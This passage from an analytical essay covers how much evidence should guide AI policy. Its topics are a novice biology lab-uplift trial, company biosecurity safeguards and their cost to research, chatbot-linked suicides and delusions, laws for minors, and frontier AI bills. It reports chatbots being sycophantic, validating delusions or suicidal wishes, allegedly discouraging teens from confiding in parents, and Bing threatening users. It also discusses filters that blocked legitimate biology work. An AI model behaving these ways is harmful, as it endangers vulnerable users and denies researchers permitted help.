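Some studies therefore test people who are using the models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. The raw scores are less impressive, at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, according to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post. In other studies, people write a plan for an attack and experts grade it. Nobody carries out the plan, so the experts have to guess whether it would work.

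Supervised laboratory work is a closer substitute for making a biological weapon. Participants practise some of the same basic skills on harmless materials, which tests whether they have the tacit knowledge that people usually gain from doing experiments rather than from reading. All these measures are surrogate outcomes, like the survival of macaques in the tecovirimat studies, so someone still has to judge what they imply about weapons.

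### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest laboratory trial. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people at most, or only short tasks. The 153 participants in this trial were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

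Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but no scientific instruction. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

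In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to 17%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* argues that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect, which seems fair. But the result does not show that the models made no difference.

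AI may have helped with single steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and statistically significant. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, but these results were not independent, because nobody can reach a late stage without passing the earlier ones.

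After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

The trial cost $1.9 million, but the time it took was a bigger problem. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and the results did not appear until February 2026.

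### What the forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the results, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

| Median forecast of people completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
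| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Writing the forecasts down beforehand stopped people from claiming afterwards that they had expected the result.

The result changed opinions about the danger only slightly. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what people would estimate if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. In that case, the median estimate was 0.7%.

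Those answers are the only numerical link between the laboratory tasks and an actual outbreak. Most of the people who gave them had just been wrong about the tasks, and no later event is likely to show whether their answers about an outbreak were correct.

### Why the trial may mislead

Real uplift could be larger than the trial found. Participants were beginners, and many used the models poorly. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped when an experiment went wrong. Someone with a biology degree could ask better questions and notice more of a model's mistakes. A determined person could also work for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

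The models also made many mistakes. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the DNA task by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. In this task, participants had to choose materials and a method before doing any laboratory work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Of these, 12 (21%) completed the task, which suggested that most of them failed during the laboratory work.

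But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 people used a correct combination and method in their last attempt. If all 12 successes came from those 29, 41% of them succeeded. If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to a correct combination and method, and they had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This is probably an overestimate, because the people who spotted the right materials may also have been more skilful. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back.

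Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be in reality. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project. Someone making a weapon would have to obtain supplies without attracting attention, and after growing a virus would still need a way to spread it. The models used in the trial had no filters, while the public versions refuse many such requests.

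However, an easier setting can understate uplift as well as overstate it, because it helps both groups. For instance, leaving out the purchase of supplies overstates uplift if AI helps little with that step and understates it if AI helps a lot.

### Newer models and trained biologists

The largest study of written plans since then found no material uplift in biology. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased Amazon model with 527 non-experts, of whom 139 worked on biological scenarios. Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved AI. They rated the model's instructions as good as an expert teacher's in 19% of the biological cases, but the plans did not improve enough to count as material uplift. The model did provide material uplift with radiological weapons, and Amazon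 changed it before release.

Gupta and colleagues set a strict rule for counting uplift in advance, which protects against wishful interpretation. The improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both when people wrote a new plan with AI and when they revised an old one. But under this rule, a model that helped a great deal with new plans and little with revisions would have passed as harmless.

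In a small planning trial, the AI company Reflection compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing rival, rather than with the internet alone, and found no statistically significant result (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Comparing with a rival is reasonable for measuring how much one more release adds to the danger. But if every company uses the previous model as its baseline, each may find only a small increase while the total grows large.

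Trained biologists show clearer gains from AI when writing plans. In a virology trial that Anthropic reported in April 2026, biologists without AI averaged 27% of the available marks, while those using its Mythos Preview model earned up to 68%, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's tests. Plans written with the model still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures.

In November, Anthropic published results from expert teams using Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's finding that 27 of 32 participants thought they could not have done their task in the 16 hours available without the model. No team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants were also guessing what would have happened without the model, and such guesses can be unreliable. During the Active Site trial, people using AI came to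 think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, called the evidence on laboratory work mixed and suggested that people with basic university training might gain more than novices. Experts may already be trying to misuse the models. That month Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This is evidence about who might seek help, but it doesn't show how much they would gain.

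By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI improves written and computer-based work in biology, including that of specialists. The evidence about what novices can do in a laboratory with AI still came mainly from studies of models released in 2025. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues described trials of newer models as future work, and Reflection had only begun its own laboratory trials.

Biosecurity specialists disagree about how reassuring the 2025 result is. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already concluded from example conversations that models could guide a motivated user. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills. The low completion rates in the Active Site trial suggest that even those skills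 are hard to learn alone in eight weeks.

### Safeguards without proof

AI companies added safeguards without waiting for this research. In May 2025, a month before the Active Site trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. The safeguards included filters on dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model. In Anthropic's own small trial, people planning with Opus 4 had scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. Gupta and colleagues include this figure in their comparison of earlier studies. OpenAI took a similar step in July with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

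Later decisions followed the same pattern. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" in June 2026 whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could misuse Mythos 5, but treated the model as having reached CB-1 anyway. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards on the public version.

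The case for acting early depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose, using the forecasters' figures, that a model with large laboratory uplift would raise the annual risk of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. If an outbreak costs $1 trillion, the added risk costs an average of $4 billion a year. If safeguards would prevent half of that, they are worth $2 billion a year when the model is dangerous. Suppose they also cost $200 million a year in lost research, whether or not it is. The net benefit is then $1.8 billion if the model is dangerous, and the evidentiary threshold is

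0.2 / (1.8 + 0.2) = 10%.

A company that put the chance of large uplift above 10% should therefore apply the safeguards, even if it thought the model was probably harmless. If lost research cost $1 billion a year, the threshold would be 50%, and above $2 billion the safeguards would never be worthwhile. These calculations rest on opinions and invented costs, but they show that the cost to science matters as much as the probability of danger.

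Another reason to act early is that filters take months to develop, and a trial that starts when a model is released may not produce results until several newer models have replaced it. A company can also loosen a filter later, but it cannot undo an attack or recall a model that people have already downloaded.

The Active Site result counts against the more alarming expectations of 2025, and a company that ignored it would be treating evidence as relevant only when it suggested danger. But the result does not show that the 2025 safeguards were unnecessary, because its confidence interval includes effects as large as the one in Anthropic's planning trial, and the study did not test people with more training.

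Safeguards are also hard to relax if a company must keep them whenever it "cannot rule out" uplift, because no trial can show that uplift is exactly zero. American officials had a similar problem with needle exchanges, since they could not easily show that the exchanges never encouraged drug use. To avoid keeping safeguards by default, a company would have to say beforehand how small an effect would justify relaxing them.

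### The cost to legitimate science

Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with a filter that redirected almost all biology questions to a less capable model. This kept would-be attackers from using Fable 5 for biology, but it also affected people asking about symptoms or laboratory results. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company chose this so that people in other fields could use the model weeks or months sooner.

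An update in August reduced the biology-related switches by about 85%. But the filters still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Vaccine researchers may have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, so their questions can look much like an attacker's.

Restrictions hinder legitimate research less when identified scientists can use a less restricted model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that by November researchers could apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme. Such a programme still excludes people who cannot prove their credentials, and a trained scientist with bad intentions might pass the checks. It is hard to measure how much the remaining restrictions hinder research because nobody records the experiments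 that researchers abandon.

An evaluation of the safeguards has to check whether they were running as well as how they perform in tests. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in the company's safeguards, which Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report.

### Companies as judges of their own evidence

Anthropic chooses the tests for its models, decides what the results mean and sells the models, so it has an incentive to conclude that a model is safe enough to release. A company could also gain from exaggerating the danger, because a frightening model sounds powerful and strict rules may burden smaller rivals more. These incentives don't show that a particular decision was wrong, but they are reasons to want someone else to check it.

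The biggest weakness is that the threshold has no clear cutoff. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but wanted to know what higher scores would have changed the verdict. The verdict relies heavily on the opinions of a few experts, and the company can revise the threshold itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that it did so for novel weapons in August. The news site gentic.news argues that when tests cannot measure a threshold well, companies will tend to conclude that a model has not crossed it, and proposes intermediate warning levels. Anthropic has partly avoided this problem by applying the protections for both thresholds, even though it concluded that its models had crossed only the lower one.

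The FDA wrote its standard for animal evidence before it considered tecovirimat, and a separate organisation, the drug's developer, had to meet it. AI companies could move closer to that arrangement by publishing, before testing starts, the result that would trigger each safeguard. Outside evaluators can also help. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, now has employee-like access to the company, and that SecureBio is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator.

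The Active Site trial was only partly independent of the AI industry. It received money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, and the forum had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The researchers kept control of the design, registered their main outcome in advance and hid the group assignments from the data analysts. These precautions make the result easier to trust, but the next trial will still need a funder and companies willing to provide their models without filters.

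## Chatbots and self-harm: court cases, company data and laws for minors

AI companies restricted biology questions before any known attack had involved a chatbot, but in the case of suicide, deaths came before restrictions. American families have sued over relatives who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Other users have developed delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. Chatbots are often sycophantic (they agree with users too readily), so they might confirm a delusion or a wish to die.

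A chatbot might also prevent a suicide, for instance by persuading someone to call a crisis line. Restricting chatbots could therefore reduce or increase the number of suicides, depending on whether chatbots cause more than they prevent.

### Why nobody can run the decisive trial

No ethics committee would let researchers assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot suspected of making them worse. Researchers could test, under clinicians' supervision, a chatbot they expected to help, but that would not show what happens when a teenager uses an ordinary product alone.

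Suicide is also too rare for a small trial. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, a one-year trial would need about 170,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the risk.

Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't could also mislead, because those who choose chatbots may already be at higher risk of suicide. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts who turn to chatbots, cites a theory that believing others would be better off without you contributes to wanting to die. People who feel this way may also prefer confiding in a chatbot to troubling a friend. Chatbot users would then have a higher suicide rate even if chatbots had no effect, much as Vancouver's most frequent needle-exchange visitors had a higher rate of HIV.

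### Conversations in court

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) lists many of the early cases. The mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. Another lawsuit concerns a 13-year-old who told a Character.AI chatbot called Hero about suicidal thoughts and died in November 2023. The plaintiffs argue that the chatbot deepened the child's distress and replaced real-life support. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over teenage suicides, according to a Guardian report cited in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026). Because they settled, no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

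In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

Transcripts are unusually detailed evidence because they record exactly what a chatbot wrote to someone in danger, and in what order. They may be enough to show that a company built a defective product, but they cannot show whether the person would have survived without the chatbot. Lawsuits are also a one-sided sample, because they leave out cases in which a chatbot talked someone out of suicide.

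### A million users a week

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. The company also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the two groups overlap.

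That number has to be compared with how many users would be planning suicide anyway. If 1% of people plan suicide at some point in a year, and each of them spends five weeks doing so, then about 0.1% of people are planning suicide in any given week. Among 800 million users, that would be 800,000 people, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

The same reasoning applies to deaths. If ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the world average of about 9 per 100,000 a year, roughly 1,400 of them die every week, and some will have talked to ChatGPT shortly beforehand. If chatbots increased the risk by 10%, about 7,000 more users would die each year, and if they reduced it by 10%, about 7,000 fewer would. OpenAI's count of conversations could be the same in either case. Unlike with bowel perforations after colonoscopies, counting cases isn't enough here, because suicidal planning is common without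 chatbots.

The count is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that a system sensitive enough to find rare conversations will also flag some harmless ones. If, for example, 1,000 out of a million users are planning suicide, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 900 people correctly and 999 by mistake.

### What psychiatrists have seen

Medical records avoid some of the selection bias in lawsuits. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, including 11 with delusions and 6 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another 32 seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so these figures are a poor guide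 to how common either outcome is.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group had collected from people who believed a chatbot had caused harm. Clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Four reports, all from relatives or others close to the person, described a suicide. Only 13 of the 185 concerned someone under 18.

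Most of the harms with a known date began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that it later acknowledged was too sycophantic. The timing fits a causal effect, but the support group only started collecting reports in August 2025, and people may be more likely to report recent harms. Morrin and colleagues treat the reports as an early warning, not as evidence of causation.

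Individual case reports describe what happened in more detail, and the details often point to other causes:

- Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice. They attribute the episode mainly to drugs.
- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had not been sleeping, so doctors looked for a physical illness.
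- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who began spending most evenings with a chatbot after doctors had already diagnosed psychosis. The chatbot cannot have started his illness, though it may have made treatment harder.

Psychiatrists disagree about what should follow from such evidence. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that it cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, agrees that nobody has proved a causal link. But in Aarhus University's *New research*, he argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, and that governments should stop leaving safety to the companies. These positions are compatible, because warning patients with schizophrenia does little harm and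 so requires much less evidence than concluding that chatbots cause psychosis.

### Following users over time

A survey that questions the same people twice can show whether chatbot use comes before a decline in wellbeing. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up about a year later. People who kept using chatbots for companionship had lower wellbeing at the end, apparently because they spent less time with other people. But only 439 people (37%) answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for the dropouts statistically, but this cannot show what happened to someone who left because they were in crisis. Loneliness may also have led people both to keep using the chatbot and to feel worse.

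Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used difference-in-differences to compare Reddit posts by people who had started using companion chatbots with posts by similar people who had not. After starting, the chatbot users wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts than the comparison group. They also wrote more about grief, which suggests that losing a partner, for example, might lead someone both to download a companion chatbot and to become suicidal.

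### Simulated patients

Researchers can safely test how a chatbot responds to someone in crisis by having a person or another AI model play that role. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checks one such automated test, VERA-MH, against human judgments.

OpenAI also tests its models on difficult conversations. In October 2025 it reported that its updated GPT-5 model responded as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. The company defines what counts as a good response, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

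The harder problem is that a good response is a surrogate outcome, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line every time without anyone calling it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) looks at the next step, when the user refuses. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that danger usually builds over days or weeks, so testers should examine whole conversations instead of single replies. Even a realistic simulation shows only what the chatbot does, not how a suicidal person would react.

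### Trials with ordinary adults

Researchers can ethically randomize people who are not in crisis. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial run for OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab with 981 people (average age 40). Participants were randomly assigned to text or one of two kinds of voice chat, and to personal, impersonal or self-chosen topics. They had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and most used it for little longer.

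The differences between the randomized groups were small. People who discussed personal topics ended up about 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot.

The trial became better known for showing that heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end. But it did not randomize how long people chatted, so a bad month could have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

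A smaller trial did include such a group. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. After three weeks, the researchers found no significant overall effect on social health. There is also some evidence that apps designed to improve wellbeing can help. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students who used a wellbeing app called Flourish gained a stronger sense of belonging, while the control group barely changed.

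The most precise result comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), which compared AI that sought a relationship with users with AI that avoided one. Relationship-seeking AI briefly improved people's mood, but after a month it had made no detectable difference to their emotional health. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, which rules out all but a very small average effect.

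The average effect can be close to zero even when a few users are badly harmed. If relationship-seeking AI made one user in a thousand worse by two standard deviations, the average would move by only 0.002 standard deviations. Among 800 million users, that would be 800,000 people. These trials are therefore good evidence that a few minutes of use a day does not harm the typical adult, but they provide almost no evidence about a suicidal 14-year-old who chats for hours.

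### What governments did

Governments acted mainly on individual cases. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on companion chatbots, which the mother of the 14-year-old in Florida had supported. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referring users to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break.

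On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that this would in effect ban all companion chatbots for children.

A ban needs more evidence than a referral to a crisis line. A referral does little harm even if it is useless, so its evidentiary threshold is close to zero. A ban could take away something that helps. Aquilina cites a survey of almost 11,000 teenagers in which a quarter said they used chatbots for mental health support. Suppose that a ban would prevent three suicides a year per million teenage users if chatbots do more harm than good, and cause one if they do more good than harm. The threshold is then 1 / (3 + 1), or 25%. If the two numbers were equal, the threshold would be 50%. No study has yet shown which number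 is larger.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. The following month, US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable to win users' trust and misled the public about its safety. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents, according to the Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026).

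The eight states suing OpenAI cite examples of dangerous conversations and published research on delusions and other harms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Coached Children to Harm Themselves* (2026). They are suing under consumer protection laws, which generally let a state win by showing that a company made misleading claims about safety, so they may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. American tobacco companies lost in court over similarly misleading claims about "light" cigarettes.

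*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all the attorneys general in the suit except Arizona's are Republicans. OpenAI responded that no system can be perfect, that its protections for young people are better than many competitors', and that any policy should cover the whole industry.

The companies had already made changes. A week after the Californian parents sued, OpenAI said it was starting to route conversations showing acute distress to models that reason longer before answering (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). It later added parental controls, and in August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens. Character.AI went further in November 2025 and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

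California's law requires reporting but no evaluation of its effects. From July 2027, operators must tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users are in distress, because detection has improved or because the system makes more mistakes. The number will not show whether those users called a crisis line or survived.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

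The closest example of a law with a built-in evaluation is Australia's age limit for social media. Since 10 December 2025, it has required platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts.

The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, began evaluating the law before it took effect. According to its *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), the regulator recruited 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with a parent, and will survey them five times over two years. With permission, it also tracks some children's phone use and links survey answers to school and health records. The government must review the law within two years of its start.

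The first results, in the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), cover 803 children aged 10 to 15.

| | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

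Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that children's wellbeing, sleep, psychological distress and use of AI chatbots did not change significantly. The most common reason children gave for still having an account was that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age.

These results show that platforms were enforcing the law poorly, but they don't show that social media is harmless. If losing an account improves a child's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, and only one child in ten loses an account, average wellbeing rises by 0.02. The smallest statistically significant change in the survey's average scores was 0.09.

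The law's effect will also be hard to isolate in the evaluation because the law applies nationwide. The regulator plans to compare children who gave up their accounts with children who kept them, but the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how strict their parents are. Researchers at the University of Newcastle included older teenagers in a separate study of 408 adolescents. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Older teenagers are a useful comparison, though an imperfect one if they lose contact with younger friends who leave.

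Dropouts also threaten the evaluation. The regulator expects about half the participants to drop out at each wave, which would leave only 450 to 560 pairs at the end. By May 2026, only 127 children were still sharing their phone data. Some benefits may take five to ten years to appear, long after the evaluation ends.

The regulator is evaluating a law that it also enforces. To protect the evaluation's independence, it has given its academic partners the right to publish whatever they find, but other researchers will not get the data. Still, none of the American chatbot measures included an evaluation nearly this extensive. It detected the poor enforcement within months, while there was time to correct it.

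### Who holds the data

Chatbot companies hold most of the evidence that could answer the question. They know who used which model, for how long and what each side wrote. Outside researchers mostly depend on the companies' cooperation or on volunteers who donate their conversations. The OpenAI and MIT trial had eleven authors, four of whom worked at OpenAI. Two of the researchers who analysed the 185 harm reports have disclosed that they receive OpenAI funding for other work. The Federal Trade Commission can demand internal records, and the lawsuits may force OpenAI to hand some over, but neither route automatically gives scientists access.

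A company could also run a trial that nobody else could, by giving a safety update to randomly chosen users a month before everyone else. No one would get a chatbot more dangerous than the one they already had, although delaying a promising update would still need an ethical justification. If 10 in 100,000 users die by suicide each year, detecting a 10% reduction within that month would take about 180 million people in each group. ChatGPT has enough users, but OpenAI does not know which of them have died. To find out, someone would have to match accounts to death records in many countries, using names and birth dates that many users have never given.

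## Frontier AI laws: how much evidence should come first

The disasters that most worry legislators about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have never happened, so researchers cannot study past cases as they can with chatbots and suicide. Someone might use a model to kill thousands of people, or a developer might lose control of a model that can act on its own. Either event would show that the danger was real, but only after it had caused harm.

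### Why California's governor vetoed SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for severe dangers, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to switch a model off. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage.

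*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes two of the objections. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models caused such harm. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

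Besides the lack of evidence, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although a cheaper model might be just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but left open what evidence short of a catastrophe would be enough.

### The case for waiting

In 2024, 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that would be hard to reverse. They also called for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that already posed by existing technology such as search engines. Uplift studies in biology try to measure this.

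Arvind Narayanan, one of the 17, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor raised a more basic objection in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They argued that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI is "not meaningful", because there is no past data to check the estimates against.

Threshold calculations have a serious problem when no one knows how likely a disaster is. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion and a rule that prevents it costs $10 billion, the rule is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 0.1%. No data can currently distinguish a chance of 0.01% from one of 1%, so whoever guesses the chance decides the answer. A government that rejects the rule without making a guess is still acting as if the chance were below 0.1%.

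### Why the available evidence may be biased

Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for evidence biases policy towards the risks that are easiest to study. Researchers can easily test whether a model makes openly racist statements, but subtler bias is harder to find, and effects on a whole society are harder still. A long run without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

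Companies also choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause that other developers could have learned from. Companies even have a reason not to investigate, because a memo describing a danger can help the other side in a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns businesses about this.

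They therefore distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, for example by forbidding a release. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them test a model and report the results. A lack of evidence about a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because they produce the missing evidence.

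They list 15 such measures, mainly of these kinds:

- *Public institutes* that study AI risks and evaluate models.
- *Registration* of frontier models with the government, including basic facts about their scale, purpose and computing power.
- *Risk assessments* by the developer and by an independent party, with a plan for reducing the risks.
- *Records* of security measures and of how to shut a model down.
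- *Monitoring* after release, and prompt reports of serious incidents.
- *Outside scrutiny*, through published documents, protection for whistleblowers, and courts that can compare a developer's precautions with those of its competitors.

By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one.

The two camps were never completely opposed, and they soon moved closer. In July 2025 the same 17 researchers and three others argued that policy should help generate evidence faster. They backed testing before release, public disclosure, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers. They still wanted good evidence to guide governments' choice of restrictions, so the camps still disagreed mostly about substantive rules.

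### Testing the argument for process rules

An invented example shows why a reporting rule needs less evidence than a ban. Suppose that an accident with a dangerous model would cost $100 billion, and that blocking the model would prevent the accident but cost $10 billion in lost business. The net benefit of blocking a dangerous model is $90 billion, so the threshold is

10 / (90 + 10) = 10%.

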